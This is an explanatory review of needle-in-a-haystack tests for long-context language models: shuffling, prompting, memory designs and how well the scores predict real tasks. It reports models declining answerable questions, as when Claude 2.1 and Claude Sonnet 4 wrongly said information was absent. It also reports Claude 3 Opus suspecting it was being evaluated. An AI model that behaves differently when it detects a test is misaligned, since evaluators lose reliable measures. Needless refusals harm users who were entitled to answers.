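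More importantly, the explanation gives no reason why "recall" should be more accurate. A model that can find a citation among unrelated sentences could presumably also find it in an intact opinion, unless something about the intact text interferes. Srikumar and colleagues did not examine the models' attention, and they acknowledge that other internal mechanisms could be involved.

### A foreign sentence and a native one

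The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but changed different things. Chroma planted a foreign sentence in both versions of the haystack, which interrupted the flow only in the original because the shuffled version had none. In the legal study, the needle was part of the opinion, so it fitted its surroundings in the intact text, and after the global shuffle it was no more out of place than the rest of the text.

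The out-of-place hypothesis therefore makes a clear prediction only for Chroma's experiment, and that prediction is wrong. For the court opinions it predicts little difference, because the needle never stands out, so something else must explain that gap. The explanation could be specific to legal writing. An opinion may set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a model reading the sentences in order might infer the wrong outcome from that argument. Shuffling breaks up the argument but keeps the word "affirmed". This would help explain the gap on the decision task, but not on the citation task, where the argument has no bearing on whether a string of digits appears.

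Srikumar and colleagues treat the global shuffle as equivalent to a needle test and conclude that needle tests overestimate performance on legal documents. But they did not run a standard needle test, which would insert a sentence from elsewhere into an intact opinion. In the global shuffle, the target sentence comes from the opinion itself and the surrounding text is incoherent. Their results therefore don't show how a standard needle test on these documents would compare with the real task.

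### Earlier and later comparisons

Earlier work on padding gave a hint of Chroma's result. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) gave five models true-or-false questions that depended on two facts. For example, a model had to work out that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton from separate paragraphs comparing each of them with Julie Baker. The researchers padded the texts to as many as 3,000 tokens with either a continuous passage from a book or unconnected paragraphs from other questions of the same type, leaving out any that mentioned the same people or things.

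Levy and colleagues expected the book to be easier to ignore because it was so unlike the relevant paragraphs. But for most models, accuracy fell further with the book, so continuous prose again did more harm than disconnected text. The two kinds of padding also differed in subject and style, so the book's coherence may not have been the cause. The researchers never tested sentence order itself, because they avoided strings of unrelated sentences, which they considered unlike anything a user would give a model.

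Li and colleagues put whole Wikipedia articles in random order, which hurt the Gemma 3 models and the long-context Qwen2.5 models more as length increased. Other models showed no consistent pattern, and some did better with the articles in random order. Each article stayed intact, so these results provide little evidence about coherence between sentences.

No one appears to have published a rerun of Chroma's shuffling test on 2026 models. Chroma presents its findings as describing models in July 2025 and expects that further training could make performance more consistent.

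### Why coherent text might get in the way

It is easier to explain why shuffling does no harm than why it helps. The answer to a needle question usually lies in one sentence, so a model can find it without following the links between the others. Shuffling does harm when those links matter. *eTracer* (2026) describes a model that uses surrounding sentences to judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a statement, and shuffling them lowered its score for detecting contradictions by 21.1%. Models can also cope with heavy disorder when they only have to extract an answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models answered competition mathematics questions from written reasoning whose lines were in random order, with almost no loss. With every word of the reasoning in random order, DeepSeek-V3.1 still got 89.67% right, compared with zero when it had no reasoning.

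Models may find the needle more easily in a shuffled haystack because coherent text draws more attention away from it. A model trained on ordinary prose learns to connect a pronoun to a name and a conclusion to its premises, and a shuffled haystack contains fewer such connections. If this is right, the needle should receive a larger share of attention in the shuffled haystack, and the difference should grow with the haystack's length.

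*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) provides a way to test this. In five open models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liu measured the share of attention that selected heads sent from the end of the prompt to the needle. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the right answer lost almost no probability until the needle's share fell to about 0.35, below which the loss rose steeply. A threshold like this could explain why Chroma's effect was small on average, since a little extra attention would help only the prompts near the threshold.

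In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored between 96% and 100% with neutral filler at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but the filler consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, all of which are incoherent. Liu's finding that length barely reduces accuracy may not hold for 32,000 tokens of connected prose. Liu didn't compare coherent with shuffled text, and measuring attention alongside errors doesn't prove that one causes the other.

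Shuffling may also help because coherent passages make better distractors. A paragraph in which Graham recalls some advice about writing resembles an answer only while its sentences stay together. Once they are scattered, it is unclear who "he" is in "He told me to cut the first page." If so, shuffling should help most when the needle and the haystack share a subject, and wrong answers in the original version should often come from such passages. It should help little when the needle is about rerankers and the haystack is Graham's essays, which have no passages that resemble the answer. Chroma reports an improvement across its pairings of needles and haystacks, which suggests that distractors are at most part of the cause.

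The arrangement of distractors can matter a great deal, but not always in the direction this account predicts. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) asked models to find a correctly sorted sequence among others that were nearly sorted. The nearly sorted sequences hurt performance when they were scattered through the text, but placing them all next to the correct one restored performance completely. Shuffling an essay scatters its near-answers, so by analogy it should make the task harder. The analogy is loose, because Chroma's needle was not usually next to the passages that resembled it.

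The harm might also come from the sentences next to the needle. Because a model takes in information from earlier tokens, it may partly absorb a sentence planted in the middle of an argument into that argument. In a shuffled haystack, the neighbouring sentences don't form an argument that could absorb the needle. If this explanation is right, shuffling only the paragraph around the needle should bring most of the gain, and shuffling everything except that paragraph should bring little. The drop from local shuffling in the legal study seems to be evidence against this, but those needles belonged in the surrounding text, and the model may have needed the neighbouring sentences to interpret them.

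Researchers could also test a version of the "recall" idea. A shuffled haystack resembles a list of separate statements, and a model may search a list differently from an essay. If so, numbering an essay's sentences in their original order and putting each on its own line should produce some of the same gain as shuffling.

Finally, a model might find the needle in a coherent essay but reject it as a mistake because it breaks the argument. Shuffling would remove that reason to reject it. If so, models should reply that the text contains no answer more often with the original haystack than with the shuffled one. This should be especially true of the Claude models, which tended to give such replies when Chroma added distractors.

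## When an out-of-place needle makes the test harder

Claude 2.1 seems to have lost most of its points on the Dolores Park test because it found the needle but declined to answer from it. In December 2023, Anthropic reported raising the model's score from 27% to 98% without changing the haystack, the needle or the question.

### Claude 2.1 and the sandwich

Anthropic planted the Dolores Park sentence in a long document and asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. Claude 2.1 often replied that the essay did not provide a definitive answer, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*, a blog post critical of the company. Anthropic then supplied the first words of the reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". This raised the score to 98%, as Willison noted in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023).

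After that opening, the likeliest continuation is a sentence copied from the document. Splitting the score into two factors makes the effect clearer:

score = f × r

Here f is the share of prompts in which the model finds the needle, and r is the share of those in which it then answers from the needle. With the opening, f × r was 0.98, so f was at least 0.98. If f was the same without the opening, r was about 0.28, so the model did not answer from the needle in nearly three out of four prompts where it had found it. The opening may also have helped the model find the needle, since it turns the question into a search for one sentence to copy. In that case, r without the opening was somewhat higher than 0.28.

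In a passage quoted in AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, Anthropic said it had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from a document that doesn't contain enough information to justify the answer. It believed this had made the model less willing to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. The same training apparently reduced errors elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2.0 and was three to four times less likely to wrongly state that a document supports a claim.

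In another of Anthropic's examples, researchers inserted a sentence declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and Claude 2.1 would not acknowledge the holiday. This is hard to count as a failure, since a lawyer might prefer it to a reply that confidently confirmed the holiday. A reply that mentioned the sentence and called it suspicious would be better than either.

Anthropic also tested sentences that belonged to the document. AI Sidequest reports that the model did not have the same problem with them, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that the added opening improved those scores too. Both reports can be true if Claude 2.1 was somewhat reluctant to answer from any single sentence and much more reluctant when the sentence didn't fit.

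A fair objection in the blog post is that the needle names the *best* thing to do, while the question asked for the *most fun*. A careful reader might also decline to treat these as the same. The jump to 98% doesn't show whether this mismatch or the needle's oddness had held the model back, because a model that has to quote the most relevant sentence will quote the one about the sandwich either way. The contrast with natural sentences is better evidence that oddness mattered, though it comes from a company defending its own product.

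Reluctance alone also doesn't explain why Claude 2.1 did worse in Kamradt's grid as the input grew. Perhaps one sentence about a park looks more like an error in 500 pages on startups than in five. Or the model may put less attention on the needle in a longer text, and its training to be cautious may keep it from answering when that attention is too low.

### Claude 3 Opus and the pizza toppings

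Anthropic kept the added opening when it tested its next models. The *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a needle test with 30 question-needle pairs and two haystacks, Graham's essays and a mixture of Wikipedia, legal, financial and medical documents. Each prompt ended with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", because this "improves recall by reducing refusals". With this opening, Claude 3 Opus averaged 99.4% over all lengths. Claude 2.1 scored 92.7% at 200,000 tokens, slightly ahead of two of the newer models, Claude 3 Sonnet (91.4%) and Claude 3 Haiku (91.9%). The card has no scores without the opening, so we don't know how often the Claude 3 models would refuse without it. The opening also makes these scores hard to compare with those of companies that ask only the question.

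In one of these runs, published in March 2024, the needle was a sentence stating that the most delicious pizza topping combination was figs, prosciutto and goat cheese. Opus quoted it correctly, then added that it seemed out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. Opus also wrote that it suspected someone had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". In a post reproduced in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*, an Anthropic staff member said the model seemed to suspect that it was being evaluated.

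The remark is good evidence that a model can notice a needle's poor fit without being asked to look for it. Opus also pointed out that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings, which means the needle had no competing answers. But it wrote this after quoting the needle, so the remark doesn't show that oddness helped it find the sentence. Anthropic says such replies occurred "in certain instances" but gives no count.

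Recognising the test could raise or lower a model's score. Opus had already quoted the needle when it voiced its suspicion, because the prompt all but required it to. Without that prompt, the same suspicion might have led it to refuse, as Claude 2.1 did. A model might instead learn that an odd sentence in a long prompt is usually the one the tester wants, and answer from it more readily than from a stray sentence in a real contract. Kamradt's code and needle have been public since November 2023, so newer models may well have seen both in training, and some may be able to give the sandwich answer without the haystack.

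Anthropic cautiously concluded that the contrived nature of the task could become a limitation as models improve. A high score would then show how a model behaves when it can tell that someone has hidden a sentence for it to find, but not whether it treats ordinary documents the same way. Adding more needles of the same kind would not answer that question.

### Prompts that forbid invention

A user's prompt can also make a model less likely to answer. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about 2 million tokens long, which they condensed to fit each model's context window. They wrote the facts to suit the story, so these needles were not out of place. They gave each model a 30-question quiz at ten lengths and ten depths with each of two prompts. Both prompts allowed answers that clearly followed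 from the text. The stricter one also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it up."

The table gives results with the window full. The last two columns show how often the models avoided inventing an answer.

| Model | Tokens | Facts found, standard prompt | Facts found, strict prompt | No invention, standard prompt | No invention, strict prompt |
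|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 272K | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175K | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128K | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

Only GPT-5 mini changed much. Its score for not inventing answers rose 17 points and its score for finding facts fell 17, as if the prompt had only raised its threshold for answering. In the formula above, r fell by about a fifth. The other models' small changes are within the noise for a test this size.

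Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that a model could get a perfect score of 100% on the measure of invented answers by refusing every question. They also found that GPT-5 mini's extra failures clustered in inputs longer than 60% of its context window, with the facts in the middle or later. A model that is reluctant to answer can therefore fail more as the text grows, producing a heat map that looks like memory loss. This may be part of what happened to Claude 2.1.

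They then scattered ten facts through the text in different patterns. With the strict prompt, GPT-5 mini found none of them when most were near the middle. However, they ran only one quiz per pattern, and a model that has answered "Not mentioned" to one question may be more inclined to repeat it for the rest.

### A memory that cannot hold everything

The models discussed so far can in principle access every earlier token. Standard attention stores two vectors for each token, a key for finding it and a value for reading it, so its memory grows with the text. Other designs save computation by using a memory of fixed size, so they must lose some information once a text is long enough. A fact unrelated to the text around it seems likely to be lost.

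Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, compare three such designs. Each keeps a single matrix S, into which every token writes its value v under its key k. A later token reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query vector, and gets back the values whose keys resemble the query. The designs differ in how they update S:

- **Mamba 2** fades the whole matrix a little before each entry: S becomes αS + vkᵀ, with α between 0 and 1.
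- **DeltaNet** corrects only what S holds under the new key: S becomes S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ, where β sets how strongly it writes.
- **Gated DeltaNet** does both, so it can fade old material and also make precise corrections.

If α stayed at 0.999, a needle written into Mamba 2's matrix would keep 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and 2% after 4,000. The model actually computes a new α at each token and can slow the fading, but each α fades the whole matrix at once. DeltaNet's weakness is that it has no quick way to clear out entries that are no longer needed. A matrix has room for only as many fully separate keys as it has dimensions, and after that each new entry disturbs older ones.

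The type of filler determines which weakness matters. The table shows how often 1.3-billion-parameter models found a single needle in three of RULER's tasks.

| Design | Number in repeated filler, 4K | Number in repeated filler, 8K | Number in essays, 4K | Long random code in essays, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba 2 | 65.4% | 30.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
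| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

At 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet beats Mamba 2 by 34 points in repeated filler but loses to it by 38 points in essays. A developer who ran only the repeated-filler test would choose the wrong design for reading essays.

DeltaNet's update rule explains both of its scores. Once the matrix returns the right value for a key (Sk = v), the correction is zero. Repeated sentences produce nearly the same keys and values, so after a few rounds they should leave the matrix almost unchanged, with the needle still in it. Essays keep introducing new keys, and each one that overlaps with the needle's key overwrites part of the needle. Mamba 2 keeps fading its matrix even when the text contains nothing new.

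DeltaNet almost always kept a number hidden among repeated sentences about grass and sky, where it is about as out of place as a needle can be. This complicates the idea that a compressed memory drops whatever doesn't belong. DeltaNet lost the number when it had too much else to store. Gated DeltaNet reached the same limit at a longer length, with its score falling from 92.2% to 29.6% when the essays grew from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

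### Learning from the text while reading it

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compresses a text in another way. It limits attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens and lets the model keep training as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens, the model adjusts some of its weights to predict that stretch of text better. Any information it retains from before the 8,000-token window has to be in those weights.

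The table compares this method with full attention and several other designs, all with 3 billion parameters, by how often each found a number planted in essays. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet are combined here with the same 8,000-token window.

| Design | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Five window layers to each full-attention layer | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 29% |
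| Window only | 100% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| Window and Mamba 2 | 99% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| Window and Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 43% | 27% | 16% | 5% |
| Window and training while reading | 99% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| *Share of the text inside the window* | *100%* | *50%* | *25%* | *13%* | *6%* |

The last four designs have nearly identical scores, close to the share of the text that the window covers. They evidently find the needle when it is among the last 8,000 tokens and almost never otherwise. One of the four has no memory beyond the window, so the compressed memories of the other three did not improve their scores here.

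Yet the model that trains while reading predicted the next word of a book better than full attention did, at every position in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Much of that lead came from the early part of the text, some of it before the model had adjusted any weights, so the lead alone isn't evidence of memory. But the model kept its lead as texts grew longer, while the other designs with a small memory fell behind. This suggests that it was learning something useful from the distant text, such as its style or subject, without keeping the number.

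Tandon and colleagues conclude that compression "leaves out seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string", but they didn't test whether it keeps relevant ones. If it also lost a character's birthplace from chapter two, the problem would be that it loses details whether or not they are relevant.

The models' training schedule suggests another explanation. They trained mostly on texts of 8,000 tokens, which the window covered completely, so the longer memory didn't have to store exact strings. Only a short final stage used longer books, where repeating a distant number rarely helps to predict the next word. In Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh's tests, Gated DeltaNet still found 91.8% of numbers in 8,000 tokens of repeated filler. Combined with the window, it found only half of the numbers in 16,000 tokens of the same filler, which is again what the window alone would achieve.

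More direct evidence that fit matters comes from models that compress text into gist tokens, a few special tokens that stand in for a longer passage. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) describes a pattern it calls "lost if surprise", in which these models tend to keep details that match the surrounding text and lose unexpected ones when memory is limited. An out-of-place needle is therefore harder for them to recall than an ordinary fact. The paper also found that a long needle can be spread over several gist tokens, so that the model starts to repeat it correctly and then makes mistakes. Gated DeltaNet's trouble with long codes may have a similar cause.

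Compression can also cause a model to refuse to answer. *LatentPress* (2026) lists cases in which a model declined to answer questions from a compressed text but answered them correctly from the full text. These refusals look the same as those from a model that found the fact but treated it as unreliable. The two are hard to distinguish by inspecting the compressed memory because, as *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out, it is hard to tell which facts the memory has kept.

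### Does the test always overstate ability?

Needle tests can overstate what a model can do when it has full attention and answers readily. They greatly understated what Claude 2.1 could retrieve, giving it a score of only 27%. For designs that compress their context, whether the score is too high or too low depends on the filler and the intended use. DeltaNet's 99% in repeated filler greatly overstates how well it recalls a number from an essay. The 5% scored by the model that trains while reading suggests that it would be unreliable for quoting a clause from a contract, but is a poor measure of how well it will continue a novel.

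You can't tell from the score alone which case applies. Claude 2.1 scored 27%, almost the same as the 28% that several of the window-based designs scored at 32,000 tokens. Adding one sentence to the prompt recovered nearly all of Claude 2.1's missing answers, but no prompt at the end of the text could do that for a model whose memory no longer holds the needle.

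## What needle scores predict about real documents

Developers publish needle scores because customers want to know how a model will handle their contracts, chat histories or code. The scores would help customers predict that if higher-scoring models also did better on such tasks. Researchers who tested the same models on both found that the needle score mostly separates models that can work at a given length from those that can't.

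### Ranking models that all pass

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets full marks, and a saturated test can't rank the models that take it. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, compared the needle test with a benchmark of seven kinds of task, including summarising novels and answering questions about long documents. They ran 59 models at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table gives scores at those two lengths for seven of the models on the needle test and three of the other tasks:

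- **Questions:** the model answers a factual question from a set of search results.
- **Re-ranking:** the model picks the ten passages most relevant to a query and puts them in order.
- **Cited answers:** the model writes a longer answer and cites a passage for each sentence.

| Model | Needle | Questions | Re-ranking | Cited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 73.9 → 70.2 | 86.9 → 50.0 | 45.4 → 44.3 |
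| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.8 → 36.2 | 73.6 → 71.1 | 87.6 → 59.7 | 47.2 → 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 56.2 | 83.5 → 24.5 | 44.3 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 100 | 70.8 → 59.5 | 67.0 → 14.0 | 36.3 → 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100 → 100 | 65.2 → 57.3 | 62.1 → 14.6 | 14.4 → 3.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 → 100 | 58.5 → 47.4 | 47.9 → 5.9 | 15.5 → 2.4 |
| Qwen2 57B | 100 → 36.0 | 65.4 → 12.7 | 53.3 → 0.0 | 36.0 → 1.1 |

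At 128,000 tokens, five of the seven models had perfect needle scores, but their re-ranking scores ranged from 5.9 to 50.0.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well one test predicts the order of models on another. It is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks on the two tests, with tied models given the average of the ranks they share. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For these seven models at 128,000 tokens, the correlation between the needle test and re-ranking is only 0.13.

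Gemini 1.5 Pro accounts for much of that low correlation, because it came sixth on the needle test and first at re-ranking. Hsieh and colleagues had measured its single-needle score at 100% at this length, so its 36.2% here probably reflects some detail of the set-up, perhaps refusals like Claude 2.1's. Without Gemini, the correlation rises to 0.65, but this comes entirely from Qwen2 57B doing worst on both tests, since the other five models all had perfect needle scores.

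Yen and colleagues calculated the same statistic for 35 models at 128,000 tokens. The original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with any of the realistic tasks, and the average RULER score had a correlation below 0.85 with each of them.

A test that only sorts models into passes and failures can reach a correlation of 0.8 with performance on a real task. Suppose half of a large group of models pass, and every model that passes is better at the real task than every model that fails. The correlation is then 0.87, although the test gives no information about the order within either half. Most of the models that Yen and colleagues tested scored close to either 100% or zero on the original needle test, so the score would be little help in choosing between two models that both pass.

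RULER's multi-key task, which surrounds the needle with similar needles, spread the models' scores more evenly and predicted performance on the realistic tasks better. Questions over search results predicted it better still, with HotpotQA scores rising almost in a straight line with scores on questions about novels. Yen and colleagues credit the distractors in the search results, which agrees with the evidence on competing answers. The match may also arise partly because both tasks involve answering questions.

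No single score could predict performance on every realistic task, because two models can do about equally well on one task and very differently on another. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as good as GPT-4o at learning to label text from a long list of examples (83.9% against 86.3%), but scored only 2.9 against GPT-4o's 44.3 on writing answers with citations.

### What LongBioBench's correlation shows

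Yang and colleagues report that LongBioBench, the test built from fictional biographies, correlates at 0.853 with HELMET across 12 models at 128,000 tokens. They contrast this with 0.559, which, as they word it, is LongBioBench's correlation with RULER, not RULER's correlation with HELMET. The two figures therefore don't show that LongBioBench predicts realistic tasks better than RULER does.

Twelve models are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.96 for the first figure and about 0 to 0.86 for the second.

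Even if LongBioBench is a good predictor, the reason may not be that its needles fit the surrounding text. It also tests arithmetic, citation and whether a model reports that an answer is missing, and HELMET tests some of the same skills.

### Scoring the same needle more finely

Needle scores saturate partly because the tests mark each answer as simply right or wrong. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a Tencent model while further training extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its score on the Dolores Park test was close to 100% after 20 billion tokens of training and stayed at 100% from 50 billion onwards.

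They then gave the model the correct answer and measured its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11; at 0.99 it is 1.01. A right-or-wrong test would score both cases the same. Perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion tokens of training, so the model was still improving on the needle test long after its score had stopped rising.

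Liang and colleagues compared needle scores and perplexity with three harder benchmarks: RULER's question answering, part of LongBioBench, and MRCR, in which a model must find one particular request among several similar ones in a long conversation. The average strength of the correlation was 0.75 for the needle score and 0.82 for perplexity. The difference is modest, and both figures come from successive versions of one model, so almost any measure that improves steadily during training would correlate with the others. Perplexity also kept improving after the RULER score peaked at 100 billion tokens.

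### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of claims about 67 works of fiction, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model reads the whole book, averaging 127,000 tokens, and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing earns 25%.

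Pairing the claims shows when a model is right by luck. In one case, a model rejected a true claim by denying that a key had been found in a character's wooden chest, but accepted that the key had been found there when it judged the matching false claim.

GPT-4 Turbo judged 40.2% of the pairs correctly, although an earlier version had scored 100% on the basic needle test at 128,000 tokens in Hsieh and colleagues' evaluation. Command R, an open model from Cohere, had scored 98% on the needle test but got 19.6% on NoCha, which is worse than guessing. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. A check on seven of the books found mistakes in 21.7% of the explanations GPT-4o gave for correct judgements, so even that score may overstate its ability. Human readers who checked 152 of the claims agreed with the original labels 97.4% of the time.

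Many of the claims require a reader to combine events from the whole book, which no needle test asks for. Karpinska and colleagues therefore had readers sort 121 of the pairs by how much text a person would need to check them. The six commercial models averaged as follows:

| Evidence needed | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% |
| A longer passage | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 41.6% |

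The top row comes closest to a needle test, and its score of 59.8% is about 40 points below perfect. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that ordinary needles may be easier because they come from outside the text. However, the row includes only about 15 pairs, and each pair requires two correct judgements. If errors were independent, getting 59.8% of pairs right would mean judging about 77% of single claims correctly. Judging a claim may also require interpretation even when the evidence is a single sentence.

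In a smaller experiment, Karpinska and colleagues kept the claims the same and varied the length of the text. Four of the books were short-story collections, so the researchers could give a model either the relevant story alone or the full collection of about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the full collection. GPT-4o's score fell less, and the Gemini models' scores changed little. No model did very well even with the story alone, so length explained only part of the difficulty.

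All these scores date from mid-2024. They show that a perfect needle score guaranteed little at the time, but they can't be used to predict how today's far stronger models would do on NoCha.

### Three hundred tokens or the whole chat history

Chroma made a similar comparison in 2025 with LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. Chroma removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions and kept 306. In the full version, the model received the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and in the focused version only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens.

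Every model did significantly better on the focused version. Letting models reason before answering improved their scores on both versions but did not close the gap. Both versions used the same questions, so question difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer when given the full history. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the history didn't give the dates, but the dates were there.

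This comparison is closer to real use than a needle test, but it doesn't isolate one cause. The person who prepared the focused version had already found the relevant passages and removed possible distractors. The gap therefore combines the difficulty of finding the passages, the effect of distractors, the models' caution and any harm from length itself.

### Perfect recitation, worse answers

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the harm done by length. They took short problems that models could already solve and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, where models find it most easily, and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Graham's essays in between.

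In a separate run to measure retrieval, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference counted as a failure, a much stricter standard than most needle tests use.

The clearest result came from Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model copied 97.0% of the problems perfectly, both without the essays and with 30,000 tokens of them, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Random guessing gives about 25%.

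Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, which leaves almost nothing to distract a model. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. In a third, they put the blank space first and kept the evidence right next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 extra tokens. The first results column is for copying, and the others are for solving the problems.

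| Task | Copying, with essays | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked filler between | Blank space first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 17.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 10.8 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

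On the exam questions, all four kinds of filler hurt performance about equally, so the content of the essays mattered little. On the other tasks, essays hurt performance more than blank space did. Part of the drop with essays may have come from worse retrieval, since copying also got worse.

"Length alone" seems to cover at least two effects. Masked filler increases the distance between the evidence and the question but can't take attention from the evidence. Blank space at the start adds 30,000 tokens that can absorb attention but leaves that distance unchanged. Either change alone lowered every score. Du and colleagues suggest that models handle some positions worse because of how they were trained, which could explain the effect of distance.

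Perfect copying also doesn't prove that the model retrieved the evidence while answering. The exam prompt asked for only the number of the right option, so the model had to find the evidence and use it without writing out either step. A model might do each step well separately but fail to combine them. In the masked version, the model was less likely to simply miss the evidence, because it had no filler to search through.

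Du and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it the copy and the question in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% with no filler. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks at 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o improved from 68.4% to 72.4%.

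Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their results for commercial models were mixed. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 on the exam questions and none on adding variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, falling to 14.6%. This is well below what guessing would score, so the model may often have declined to answer or replied in the wrong format. The researchers did not measure copying in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the evidence for a loss despite perfect retrieval comes only from Llama and Mistral.

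Even a needle test without any cues would not have revealed the problem in those models, because it would measure roughly what the copying task measured. On the exam questions, Llama would have passed such a test while losing more than a third of its correct answers.

### Cues or extra work?

A model can score 100% on a needle test and 60% on a real task because the needle test contains cues that real documents lack, or because the real task requires more than finding a fact. A better needle test can remove the cues, but it would still measure only whether the model can find a fact.

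The gap between a model's needle score and its score on real documents at a single length doesn't show what caused the gap. In HELMET, Llama 3.1 8B scored 100 on needles and 59.5 on questions over search results at 128,000 tokens, a gap of 40.5 points. But the gap was already 29.2 points at 8,000 tokens, so most of it reflects questions that the model found hard even in short texts. The model lost the other 11.3 points as the text grew, and its needle score didn't reflect that loss. GPT-4o lost only 3.7 points over the same increase in length.

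Cues probably explain part of the drop in accuracy as inputs get longer. When NoLiMa restored the word overlap between question and needle, Llama 3.3 70B again found almost every needle at 32,000 tokens, and shuffling court opinions changed models' accuracy even though the facts the models needed stayed the same. Experiments by Du and colleagues show that extra work explains another part, at least for small models. No study has yet measured both parts on the same models and documents, so their relative sizes are unknown.

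### What developers report in 2026

Developers of leading models now publish scores on harder tests than the single needle. The long-context scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced the model in September 2026, all come from a version of MRCR that places eight similar requests in one conversation.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
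| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

MRCR removes two of the cues in the original test, because the needle resembles the other requests and competes with them. MRCR scores therefore show a much stronger ability than finding the Dolores Park sentence does. But GPT-6 Astra has saturated this test too, at lengths up to 512,000 tokens, and MRCR is still a test of finding text.

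Anthropic has used GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of points labelled with random codes. In one task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given point, which it can do by searching for one code. In the other, breadth-first search, it starts from a point and follows the links outward, so each lookup determines what it must look for next. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 a score of 97.5 on the first task with inputs of up to 1 million tokens, but 79.4 on the second. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and extra points.

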